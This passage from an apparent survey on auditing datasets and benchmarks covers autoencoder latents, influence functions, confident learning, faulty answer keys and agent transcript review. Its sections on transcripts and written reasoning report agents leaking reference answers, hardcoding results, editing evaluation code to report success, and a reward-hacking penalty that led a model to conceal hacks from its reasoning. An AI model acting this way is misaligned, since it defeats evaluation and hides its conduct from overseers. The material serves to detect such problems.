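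The 61,521 latents form about 1.9 billion pairs, and most of the strong links are trivial, like "dog" and "pet". The researchers therefore embed the latents' descriptions and keep only pairs with a high NPMI and dissimilar descriptions. They also drop latents for generic grammar and formatting, and pairs that are mostly active on the same or neighbouring tokens, because such pairs often represent a single concept.

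These filters can remove real artefacts. The name of a news agency and "formal news reporting" have similar descriptions, so the link between them would look trivial, even though it was the problem in Verma's collection. Filtering out grammar latents could also hide a stray punctuation mark. An auditor who suspects this kind of artefact should rank the pairs again without the filters.

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues planted small groups of generated texts in samples from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. One group was in Croatian with many emojis, another discussed baseball rules in slang, and a third gave conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The autoencoder recovered the planted links when 10 of 1,000 texts were planted, and also when 0.1% to 1% of 10,000 texts were.

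For comparison, they split the collection of 10,000 into ten batches and asked a language model to list up to ten unexpected correlations in each. The table shows in how many batches the model listed a planted link.

| Planted link | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Conservative economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
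| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The language model usually found each link in at least one batch when the link appeared in at least 0.5% of the texts, but an auditor who ran the model only once could easily have missed it. The researchers mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, and current models may well do better.

The test also somewhat favoured the autoencoder. The researchers, who knew what they had planted, counted a pair as a success if the descriptions contained certain keywords, which for the Croatian texts included "russian" and "slavic". An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice an odd pair about Slavic languages and emoticons in a list that also contains many irrelevant pairs.

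On real data, the top pairs often showed where the texts came from. In the Pile, latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software, because part of the dataset comes from StackExchange's programming forums. Latents for biography co-occurred with latents for category lists, which are typical of Wikipedia pages. In a set of internet comments, latents for offensive language co-occurred with latents for race, gender and religion.

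### The Tulu-3 phrase

The most complete case concerns Tulu-3, an openly documented language model. Jiang and colleagues searched its supervised fine-tuning data, which consists of prompts paired with model answers, for links between a latent in the prompt and a latent in the answer. Prompts with latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a typesetting language for formulas) tended to have answers with a latent for hope.

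A list of equations gives no obvious reason to mention hope, so the researchers read the examples and found that many of the responses contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". After further inspection, they identified five features of the prompt that might go with the sentence, and generated new prompts to test which of these the model had learned to associate with it. The new prompts varied in whether they were about mathematics or coding, whether they had several numbered parts or only one, and whether they featured a character.

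Tulu-3 produced the sentence in response to the specially formatted maths prompts, but the researchers' control model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, never did. Tulu-3 also added the sentence to some coding answers, more often when the problem had several parts and a character than when it had a single part and no character. So the model had linked the sentence to the format of the problem as well as to its subject.

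The link arose because the developers used another model to write many of the examples, and that model's formatting instructions included the sentence. It is unclear whether they meant Tulu-3 to learn it. The baseline language model did not report the link when it searched the same dataset.

This case goes further than most reader-based findings because the researchers tested the trained model as well as finding the correlation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an imperfect control because it differs from Tulu-3 in much more than these examples. Retraining Tulu-3 without them would be a stricter test, but a sentence this specific is unlikely to have another source.

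### Mislabelled sentences and a stray full stop

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. They tested whether latents help to train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's activations. Across 113 datasets, adding latent-based probes to a set of standard ones did not consistently improve results, even with little data or noisy labels. However, two of the latents helped them find faults in the datasets.

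One dataset was CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as acceptable English or not, based on linguists' judgements. A single latent predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.76 and seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. The researchers found that many sentences that activated it but were labelled "grammatical" were in fact ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check, so part of the 25% may reflect the models' strictness.

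The other dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. This difference almost certainly comes from how the texts were collected or cleaned, and a detector that relies on it would fail if someone deleted the final space. The probes used only the activations at the last token, so they were especially likely to pick up this artefact.

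Kantamneni and colleagues then found both problems again without an autoencoder. A plain logistic regression on the activations also flagged mislabelled CoLA sentences. The regression trained on the human-versus-AI dataset responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of the Pile.

On the CoLA sentences where the language models disagreed with the original label, however, the latent was right more often than a probe with 128 latents, which in turn did considerably better than logistic regression. A likely reason is that a flexible classifier also learns the errors in the labels, while here the labels influenced little more than which single ready-made latent was chosen.

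If a dataset has labels, an auditor should start with logistic regression and look at the texts where it is most confident and most wrong. This takes little compute and will often be enough. Latents are more useful for separating several cues that one classifier would blend together. For example, a latent for strings of numbers could identify headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78, so such strings are an obvious candidate artefact. Logistic regression was not an option in the Tulu-3 search, which had no label to train a classifier on.

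### Wrong descriptions, merged features and missing latents

The description of a latent is a guess from a few examples and can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. The description of another latent, for "living room", was correct but incomplete, because the latent worked almost perfectly in English but was not active at all on the French phrase. Counting living rooms in a multilingual dataset with this latent would show a spurious correlation with language that the autoencoder had created. Reading the texts behind a pair of latents, as well as their descriptions, would catch most such errors.

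Latents can also merge features that often occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows how this happens in artificial data with known features. In one experiment, the data had five features, two of them active on average, and the fifth was correlated with the other four. An autoencoder limited to an average of two active latents recovered all five features. With a limit of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included part of the fifth, although training had started from the correct solution.

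The training objective causes this, because an autoencoder with too few active latents can rebuild its input more accurately if each latent covers several correlated features. In a larger experiment, where 11 features were typically active but only 5 latents could be, the merged solution had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active latents.

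This is a problem for audits because an artefact is by definition correlated with something else. An autoencoder trained on the dataset under audit may combine the artefact and the legitimate feature into one latent, so they never appear as a suspicious pair. A separate reader is less likely to do this because it learned its latents from other texts, where the two features probably don't occur together. But correlations in its own training data can make two properties seem linked in the audited dataset when they are not.

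The reader's training data also determines which latents exist. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the planted-link test with a smaller reader and 16,000 latents, they recovered none of the links, and no latent in that autoencoder had a description containing "Croatian" or "Slavic". *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that autoencoders trained on web text could not represent a small chat model's refusals with a few latents, and proposes training them on chat data. In Goodfire's autoencoder, about 4,000 latents had no description, possibly because the company had removed many that related to harmful content. Such a removal would leave a serious gap for anyone auditing a dataset for toxic material.

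### Preference data

Developers also train language models on human preferences. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and chooses one, and the model learns to produce more of what annotators choose. An artefact in this data is a property of the chosen responses that is unrelated to their quality, and the best-known suspected example is length.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, examined seven such datasets. They computed embeddings for the two responses in each pair, subtracted one from the other, and trained a small autoencoder on the differences, so that each latent represents one way two responses can differ. They used 32 latents per dataset, with four active on average. One language model described each latent, and another labelled 300 new pairs using only the description. They discarded the latent if these labels did not correlate significantly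 with its activations, which guards against the kind of wrong description that Kantamneni and colleagues found.

They then estimated how each remaining latent z affects the choice, with the difference in length ℓ held constant:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, responses with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often, and refusals won 31 points less often. In HH-RLHF, a dataset meant to teach models to be helpful and harmless, responses that complied with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often. A model trained on both datasets would therefore get contradictory signals about refusals.

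The votes against refusals may be sincere rather than an artefact of flawed data collection, but they are still a problem for a developer who wants a safe model, because voters often preferred toxic answers. Relabelling these examples improved the reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 37% without lowering its overall performance. The bonus for headings and bold type is closer to a typical artefact, although formatting can also make an answer easier to read, and the regression cannot separate that benefit from a bias towards formatting itself. Movva and colleagues point out that their results are correlations and don't show what caused the annotators' choices.

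This method would probably miss rare artefacts. Each pair activates 4 of the 32 latents, so the average latent is active for one pair in eight, and a phrase that occurs in one response in a thousand is unlikely to get its own latent.

A team has to examine a reward model to find out whether it has picked up such preferences. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model whose score depends on sparse-autoencoder latents, and sorts the latents by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human choices. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds a recognisable pattern in the latents when a reward model relies on unstable features, and uses it to detect and correct such cases without retraining. The paper also suggests monitoring these latents while a language model trains against the reward model, so that developers can intervene before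 the language model learns to exploit the unstable features.

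## Finding wrong labels, duplicates and faulty test questions

A single wrong label creates no pattern that a clustering algorithm can find. If one cat photograph among 5,000 is labelled "dog", its heatmap does not fall into any group, and the counts of features and labels barely change. Auditors look for such errors by scoring each example separately. The score can measure how much the example affected the trained model, or how low a probability the model gives to the recorded label.

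### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the loss on one example would change if a training example counted for slightly more. Measuring each training example's effect directly would mean retraining without it, so a dataset of 50,000 examples would need 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from robust statistics that estimates these effects without retraining.

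Let L(z) be the loss on example z, and suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in which the parameters would have to move for the loss on z to rise fastest. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the average loss rises when the parameters leave the minimum. Giving z a small extra weight ε moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹∇L(z). That lowers the loss on z, with only small moves in directions where the average loss rises sharply. The loss on another example z′ then changes at the rate

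I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A negative value means that training on z helps the model with z′. Some papers leave out the minus sign, so when using ready-made software it is worth checking which end of the ranking contains the helpful examples. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so it changes the loss on z′ by about −I(z, z′)/n.

For a network with ten million parameters, H would have 10¹⁴ entries, so Koh and Liang avoid building it and compute only its products with vectors. The derivation also assumes a well-behaved minimum, which deep networks don't have, but they found that the approximation can still give useful information about such networks.

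### Why a wrong label scores high

Self-influence is the influence of an example on its own loss. Without the minus sign, it is

S(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

and S(z)/n is roughly how much the loss on z would rise if training had left z out. For an ordinary cat picture the rise is tiny, because thousands of other cat pictures support the same label. Nothing else supports the label of a cat marked "dog". *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the model as bending excessively to accommodate such examples.

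Logistic regression shows how large the difference can be. If p is the predicted probability of "cat", y is 1 for the label "cat" and 0 otherwise, and x holds the features, the gradient is (p − y)x, so

S(z) = (p − y)² · xᵀH⁻¹x

For example, a model might assign "cat" a probability p of 0.95 for each of two similar cat pictures. The correctly labelled picture has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and the one labelled "dog" has a squared error of 0.95² = 0.9025. The remaining factor in the score is about the same for both, so the mislabelled picture scores about 360 times higher.

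That remaining factor measures how unusual the features are, and it causes false alarms. A correctly labelled cat seen from directly above might have a p of 0.5 and a factor four times that of the other pictures. Its relative score is then 0.25 × 4 = 1, slightly more than that of the mislabelled picture. The top of a self-influence ranking therefore mixes errors with rare but valid examples. These rare examples are often the most important for training the model, so deleting everything above a cut-off would be a mistake.

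### Tracing gradients during training

A large network can memorise a wrong label, after which the loss and gradient on that example are close to zero. A method that uses only the finished model may therefore fail to flag the example.

TracIn, a cheaper method, adds up gradients from several points in training and needs no Hessian. A training step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on z′ by η times the dot product of the two gradients. Summing over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, gives

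TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_t η_t ∇L_t(z′) · ∇L_t(z)

For self-influence, the dot product is between an example's gradient and itself, so it equals the gradient's squared length. The invented figures below use squared error in place of that squared length, with equal features and learning rates.

| Checkpoint | Wrong label: probability given to it | Squared error | Right label: probability given to it | Squared error |
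|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Final | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Sum | | 1.17 | | 0.17 |

The final model fits both labels equally well, but the sum over checkpoints is nearly seven times higher for the wrong label. To save more time, auditors often use only the gradients of the last layer. TRAK, another approximation, compresses the gradients with random projections.

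### Recent tests with planted errors

Researchers usually test these methods by changing some labels at random and checking how many of the changed examples reach the top of the ranking. *f-INE* (2025) changed 20% of the labels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its method, which accounts for randomness in training, beat TracIn by only 0.05%, influence functions by 3.83% on average and TRAK by 13.85%. This suggests that auditors can find wrong labels just as well without computing the Hessian, which influence functions use.

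The results also depend on settings that an auditor would find hard to choose. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) flipped 10% of the labels and divided each self-influence score by the sum of the scores of the top-ranked training examples. Using the top 10 worked best for one network and the top 100 for another. The researchers could identify the best setting because they knew which labels they had flipped, but an auditor would not know which labels are wrong. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested the CIFAR-10 image dataset with 20% noise and found that detection also depends on which counterfactual change in training the influence score represents.

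I would expect all these methods to do worse on real data than in such tests, for two reasons that the tests themselves suggest.

Randomly flipped labels are the easiest labelling errors to detect. *Integrated Influence* (2025), which flipped 10% of the labels in training sets of 1,000 examples, points out that randomly mislabelled examples differ from one another, so the model's fit to each one depends mostly on that example itself. If annotators made the same mistake many times, each mislabelled example would help the model fit the others, and its self-influence would fall.

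Real errors are also often rarer than planted ones. Suppose a method flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones in a dataset of 10,000. If 20% of the labels are wrong, it flags 1,800 wrong labels and 400 right ones, so 82% of the flags are correct. If 2% are wrong, it flags 180 wrong labels and 490 right ones, so only 27% of the flags are correct.

### Confident learning

Confident learning finds label errors from predicted probabilities alone. The auditor splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so that no example's own label is used to train the model that checks it. The threshold t_j for each class j is the average predicted probability of j among the examples labelled j. An example labelled i is suspect if its probability for some other class j is at least t_j. If several classes reach their thresholds, only the most probable one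 counts.

Suppose pictures labelled "cat" have an average cat probability of 0.8 and pictures labelled "dog" have an average dog probability of 0.7. The method uses these averages as thresholds. A picture labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.75 passes the dog threshold, so the method counts it as a suspected dog. One with a dog probability of 0.6 passes neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count. Setting a threshold for each class keeps the method from flagging half of a class just because that class is hard to recognise.

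This method is the better one to try first for isolated errors. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities and doesn't require gradients. It also uses much the same information as self-influence, since the squared error in the logistic formula depends only on the predicted probability and the label. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* argues that self-influence has a firmer theoretical grounding than ranking by loss, but that does not guarantee that self-influence will find more real errors.

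Explanations become useful when the model has learned the labelling mistake. If annotators labelled every snowy picture "wolf", a model trained on those labels will also predict "wolf" for a husky in snow. Because the prediction agrees with the wrong label, confident learning does not flag the picture, but a heatmap would highlight the snow. A heatmap can also speed up the review of a flagged picture, for example by showing that the model responded to a second animal in the background. In that case the recorded label may be right and the picture ambiguous.

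A ready-made explanation sometimes detects errors better than a trained classifier does. For example, one latent identified ungrammatical CoLA sentences more reliably than a classifier trained on the faulty labels.

### From influential examples to suspicious words

Measuring how training examples influence a wrong prediction can help to trace the error back to the training data. Han and colleagues (2020) used this approach to look for artefacts in text datasets in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. However, the reader of a list of influential examples must still guess which part of each example mattered.

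In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) highlighted the words inside influential training examples. Their example is a toxic-tweet classifier that has learned to rely on exclamation marks. For the harmless tweet "yo! that's sick", an influence ranking might return the training example "shut up!", and a reader could easily assume that it was influential because it is rude. Highlighting the "!" exposes the artefact. On several language benchmarks with known artefacts, combining influence rankings with word highlighting could outperform either method alone, and the results of a small user study also favoured the combination.

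*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examined language models that become misaligned after training on bad advice. Selecting training examples by influence score raised or lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour, so the scores did identify examples that mattered. But the researchers could not work out what those examples had in common. Influence correlated somewhat with scores for how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but filtering by those scores worked less well than filtering by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a list made with one model may not be a reliable guide to cleaning data for another.

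### Near-duplicates

Nearly identical pictures produce nearly identical activations and heatmaps. A burst of shots of the same object therefore forms a very tight cluster, which can raise a class in the separability ranking as much as a watermark can. An auditor can tell the two apart by comparing the pictures directly, because watermarked photographs may have little in common apart from the mark.

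Clustering misses sets of duplicates that are too small to form their own cluster in the neighbour graph. A more reliable method is to compute each picture's similarity to its nearest neighbour, then inspect the pairs above a cut-off. Pairs with different labels should come first, because at least one of the two labels is probably wrong if the task allows only one per picture.

Duplicates also interfere with self-influence. If a mislabelled picture occurs five times with the same wrong label, leaving out one copy changes little because the other four remain, so all five can score low. Confident learning has the same problem when copies fall into different parts of the data, since the model used to check one copy has trained on the others. It therefore makes sense to remove duplicates, or at least keep all copies in the same part, before searching for label errors.

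Copies shared between training and test data inflate the test score. With the 19.4% overlap in Verma's news collection, a model that got all the copied articles and 90% of the new ones right would score 0.194 + 0.806 × 0.9 = 91.9%. This inflation is small, but it grows as the task gets harder. A model that got 50% of the new articles right would score 59.7%.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Language models have made faulty test questions a more pressing problem. A few wrong answers in the key hardly matter when a model gets half of a test right, but they can account for most of its apparent mistakes once it gets nearly everything right.

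In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. They turned formulas into numerical answers so that software could grade them. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and calculation tools, got 49 right.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more answers wrong. When they examined those answers with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and in each case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. On a test of 50 problems, each wrong key lowers a model's score by two percentage points. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers changed the key to accept the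 choices of convention they had observed.

Rechecking only a model's failures, as this procedure does, can raise its score but never lower it, because a wrong answer key that the model agrees with goes unnoticed. The model is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident when the answer is a number that nobody could guess. However, some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so a model and a key could conceivably share an error.

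*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026) says that surprisingly low scores prompted him and his colleagues to have Yale physicists audit existing benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, and Astra did no better. That is hard to reconcile with Astra's 98% on problems that Chandra and colleagues judged to be more advanced.

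The physicists found faults in all six benchmarks they audited. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the error cases they examined. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the main problem was the grader. In many cases, the model's solution was correct and the reference solution was wrong. For CritPt and one other benchmark, the physicists repaired questions where they could, either by correcting the solution or by adding an assumption needed for a unique answer.

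Repairing a faulty question is better than dropping it, because dropping it can overstate the model's score. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 questions, and an audit finds that 25 of its 40 failures came from faulty questions. Dropping those 25 gives a score of 60/75, or 80%. If the questions are repaired instead and the model gets 20 of them right, the score is also 80%. If it gets only 10 right, the score is 70%.

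### Reading solutions and transcripts

A score doesn't show why an answer failed. For that, an auditor needs the model's solution or, for an agent that uses tools over many steps, the transcript of what it did. The common faults leave different traces:

| Fault | Typical trace | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Sound steps lead to a different answer | An expert solves the question again |
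| Ambiguous question | Answers fall into a few groups, each with its own assumption | Add the missing assumption and rerun |
| Broken grader | The right answer appears in the transcript but scores zero | Grade a known correct answer |
| Leaked answer | The agent opens a page or file containing the solution | Block the source and rerun |

Transcripts are too long for people to read them all. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and collected about 2.5 billion tokens of logs. They analysed some of these logs with Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. An auditor writes a rubric describing a behaviour, such as searching online for the benchmark's answers, and language models look for it in every transcript. The researchers wrote rubrics for shortcuts, failures to follow instructions, tool failures,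 obstacles in the environment, self-correction and verification. They applied these rubrics to 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand.

In at least eight cases on AssistantBench, which tests web research, an agent had located the reference answer, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, two benchmarks that require working code, some agents had written plausible results directly into the program to pass the tests. The AssistantBench count may be higher, because checking flagged transcripts shows how many flags are false but not how many cases the tool missed.

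AssistantBench requires a blank answer when the agent can't find the information, but the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, specified a different answer format. Models sometimes explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer. In about 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, though some of those agents would have failed anyway.

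The worst fault was in TAU-bench, where agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. The official code for one agent included real test tasks among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the full evaluation and had to discard that agent's results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected further cases in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Coding agents had found a bug's fix in the later history of the repository they were working on, and some had modified the evaluation code so that it reported success. Grading faults also lowered scores. A scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict margins in CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

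Their own audit of TAU-bench's airline tasks found that errors and ambiguities had made the benchmark underestimate frontier agents' performance by nearly 50%. The audit measured how often an agent succeeds in all five attempts, which magnifies the effect of small faults. If a fault lowers the success rate of a single attempt from 95% to 85%, the chance of five successes falls from 77% to 44%.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what the analysis is for before writing a rubric. A search for rare events should be broad, because a person can easily weed out false alarms. To detect grading faults, the log must also include the grader's input, rubric and decision. *Transect* (2026), a newer tool for long transcripts, separates structural checks from judgements by a language model and lets the user repeat each judgement. Repetition tests whether the model is consistent, but not whether its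 judgements are correct.

### Choosing which questions to review

A practical rule is to review the questions on which several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and three models each answer 90% of the questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three will give the true answer on about 73% of the questions with wrong keys (0.9³), so the rule flags about 36 of the 50. When the key is right, all three will be wrong on only one question in 1,000 and will rarely agree on the same wrong answer, so nearly every flagged question will have a wrong key.

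Models' errors are correlated. If all three make the same mistake on 3% of the questions with correct keys, the rule adds about 29 false flags to the 36 real ones. A problem in TheoPhysEval shows a likely source of such mistakes. It asked for a black-hole calculation in four dimensions that a published paper had done in five. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without web access, three of the five agents computed lengths where the problem required areas. If their final numbers had matched, a vote would have flagged a correct key as wrong.

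For this reason, an expert should review each flagged question, and the key should never change automatically. Choosing models from different developers may reduce shared errors, but many models learn from the same literature. The rule can also miss a wrong key when only the strongest model finds the right answer. In TheoPhysEval, Astra with web access solved every problem that any other agent solved and some that they missed, so the cases where it alone disagreed with the key deserved attention too.

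Worse, the rule cannot flag a wrong answer key that the models reproduce, perhaps because it leaked into their training data. The only protection is to take a random sample of questions on which all the models' answers match the key and have an expert solve them without seeing it.

### What written reasoning leaves out

How much a model's written reasoning omits depends partly on its training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a measured example from Google's October 2026 safety report on its model *Gemini 4 Argon*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (gaming the grader instead of doing the task) also affected the model's written reasoning.

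During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so an auditor searching for them would have concluded that hacking was declining. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run, the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

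An admission in a model's reasoning is therefore a useful lead, but its absence is only weak evidence that nothing happened. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case where OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a test and then answered honestly, which the score alone could not have revealed. To find leaked answers, an auditor should also search the record of pages the model opened and files it read, and rerun the test with the suspected source blocked.

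Chandra and colleagues ran all their problems with and without web access. Without it, Astra's score fell from 49 to 46, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 both times, so looking things up explains little of their success. But blocking the web cannot remove what a model memorised in training, and the researchers concluded that the models had memorised large parts of the physics literature. They had asked for unpublished problems so that the answers would not be in that literature.

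## Kinds of artefact and what their explanations look like

To interpret a flagged cluster, a reader has to work out what its members have in common and how that feature got into the data, because the feature's source determines which records to check. A stamp in the corner may come from the website that supplied the file, while an odd outline around an organ may come from the software that processed the scan.

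| How the artefact entered | What the explanation shows | Innocent pattern that looks similar | Metadata that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks added to files | A small spot, often in the same corner | Lettering on the object itself, such as the name on a fire engine | Source of each file |
| Collection site or device | Relevance spread over the picture, or on marks that only one site uses | A hospital that treats more severe cases | Site, device and settings |
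| Preprocessing | Relevance on borders, outlines or very fine detail | The true outline of the object | Software, version and settings, plus the unprocessed file |
| Accompanying objects or backgrounds | Relevance on a recognisable second thing | A part of the object, or a real sign of the class | Object tags, and why someone took the picture |
| Selection of subjects | Relevance on plausible features, with nothing odd to see | A sign of the disease that also varies with age or sex | Age, sex, subject number and recruitment rules |
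| Annotators' habits | Relevance on whatever the annotators went by | A valid rule that every competent annotator follows | Annotator, instructions and the evidence they had |

A first check is to count the cluster's members for each value of a metadata field, such as the hospital. If 90% of a cluster comes from a hospital that supplied 10% of the class, the hospital is a likely explanation. If the hospitals appear in their usual proportions, the cluster probably has another explanation.

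### Marks added to files

Source tags and watermarks are usually easy to recognise, but a mark may appear alongside other features from the same source. In ImageNet's "stole" class, Anders and colleagues found a group of pictures with rounded corners, all showing the same person in the same blue stole. They could not tell from the heatmaps which of these features defined the group. When they suppressed the feature in an early layer of the network, the corners lost relevance. When they suppressed it in a later layer, mainly the stole lost relevance, and the corners gained some.

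If all the pictures came from one shop, other pictures from that shop would help, because a picture with rounded corners around a different garment would separate the two features.

### X-rays from merged collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic there were few X-rays of patients with the disease, so developers merged collections. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, recreated this situation by combining 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), taken between 1992 and 2015, with 535 from a public GitHub collection that draws on many sources. The GitHub collection had 342 images with COVID-19 and 193 without. Since every NIH image predates the disease, anything that identifies an NIH image is perfect evidence against COVID-19 in the merged data.

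The resulting classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 88.6%. It classified all 45 NIH test images correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it misclassified 40% of the images without COVID-19 as positive. That is 10 errors on only 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference from the NIH images.

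Heatmaps showed that the classifier relied heavily on text-like annotations. Its evidence against COVID-19 consistently came from annotations in the upper right corner. The GitHub images without COVID-19 had different annotations from the NIH images, so they lacked this cue and the classifier often labelled them as positive.

Radiographers routinely mark left and right on X-rays, so lettering is not suspicious in itself. It becomes a problem when its style or position differs between the classes, which one could have discovered here from the collection's name alone.

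Sites can also leave physical objects in the picture. *A Neural Network Approach to Identify Left–Right Orientation of Anatomical Brain MRI* describes capsules of vitamin E or fish oil that mark one side of the head in some scans. The capsule is on the right temple in one database and on the left in another. If a model relied on the capsule, a heatmap would highlight a small spot outside the brain.

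Differences between devices are harder to see and may not be recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) groups X-rays by their frequency spectrum, which describes how much of an image's variation is coarse and how much is fine. Classifiers performed differently on the groups, and some small sets of images with unusual spectra also had unusual error rates. Because this method analyses the images rather than the explanations, it can show where a model does badly but not whether the model uses the spectrum.

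### How an artefact spreads from a general-purpose model

Kauffmann and colleagues built their COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images and their captions. PubMedCLIP turns each image x into a list of numbers, Φ(x), called a representation, which developers can use for many tasks.

A representation has no class output to explain, so the researchers explained the similarity between two images instead, which is the dot product Φ(x)·Φ(x′). Their method, BiLRP, applies layer-wise relevance propagation to each unit k of the representation and multiplies the two resulting heatmaps:

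BiLRP(x, x′) = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

The operation ⊗ pairs every pixel of one image with every pixel of the other. Suppose a unit has the value 3 for both scans, and in each scan 2 of the 3 comes from lettering and 1 from the lungs. The unit adds 9 to the similarity, of which 4 comes from pairing lettering with lettering, 1 from pairing lungs with lungs, and 4 from the mixed pairs.

For pairs of COVID-19 scans, the similarity came from annotations in both scans. This analysis didn't require collection names or a diagnostic task, so someone could have run it before building the classifier.

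The classifier's formula shows how it inherited the problem. For a new scan x and training scans x_i, its output is

f(x) = Σ_i α_i Φ(x)·Φ(x_i) + θ

where training sets the weights α_i and the offset θ. Every prediction is a weighted sum of similarities, so if the similarities depend on lettering, the diagnosis can too. Inheritance is not automatic, because a classifier has little reason to use the lettering if it is unrelated to the label in its own training data. In the merged X-rays it was related.

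A representation can also suppress the features that a task needs, which is harder to repair later. Kauffmann and colleagues tested three general image models on ImageNet images of trucks and fish. CLIP rated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner of the image. In the fish images, all three models responded to the people holding the fish and hardly at all to the fish themselves. The researchers then built classifiers on each model and measured their accuracy on the original test images and on images where the logo or the person was no longer informative.

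| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo result is clear, because only CLIP lost more than a point. The fish result is weaker, because the model trained with labels also lost two points, which suggests that pictures with people are somewhat harder anyway. Only BarlowTwins lost much more than that.

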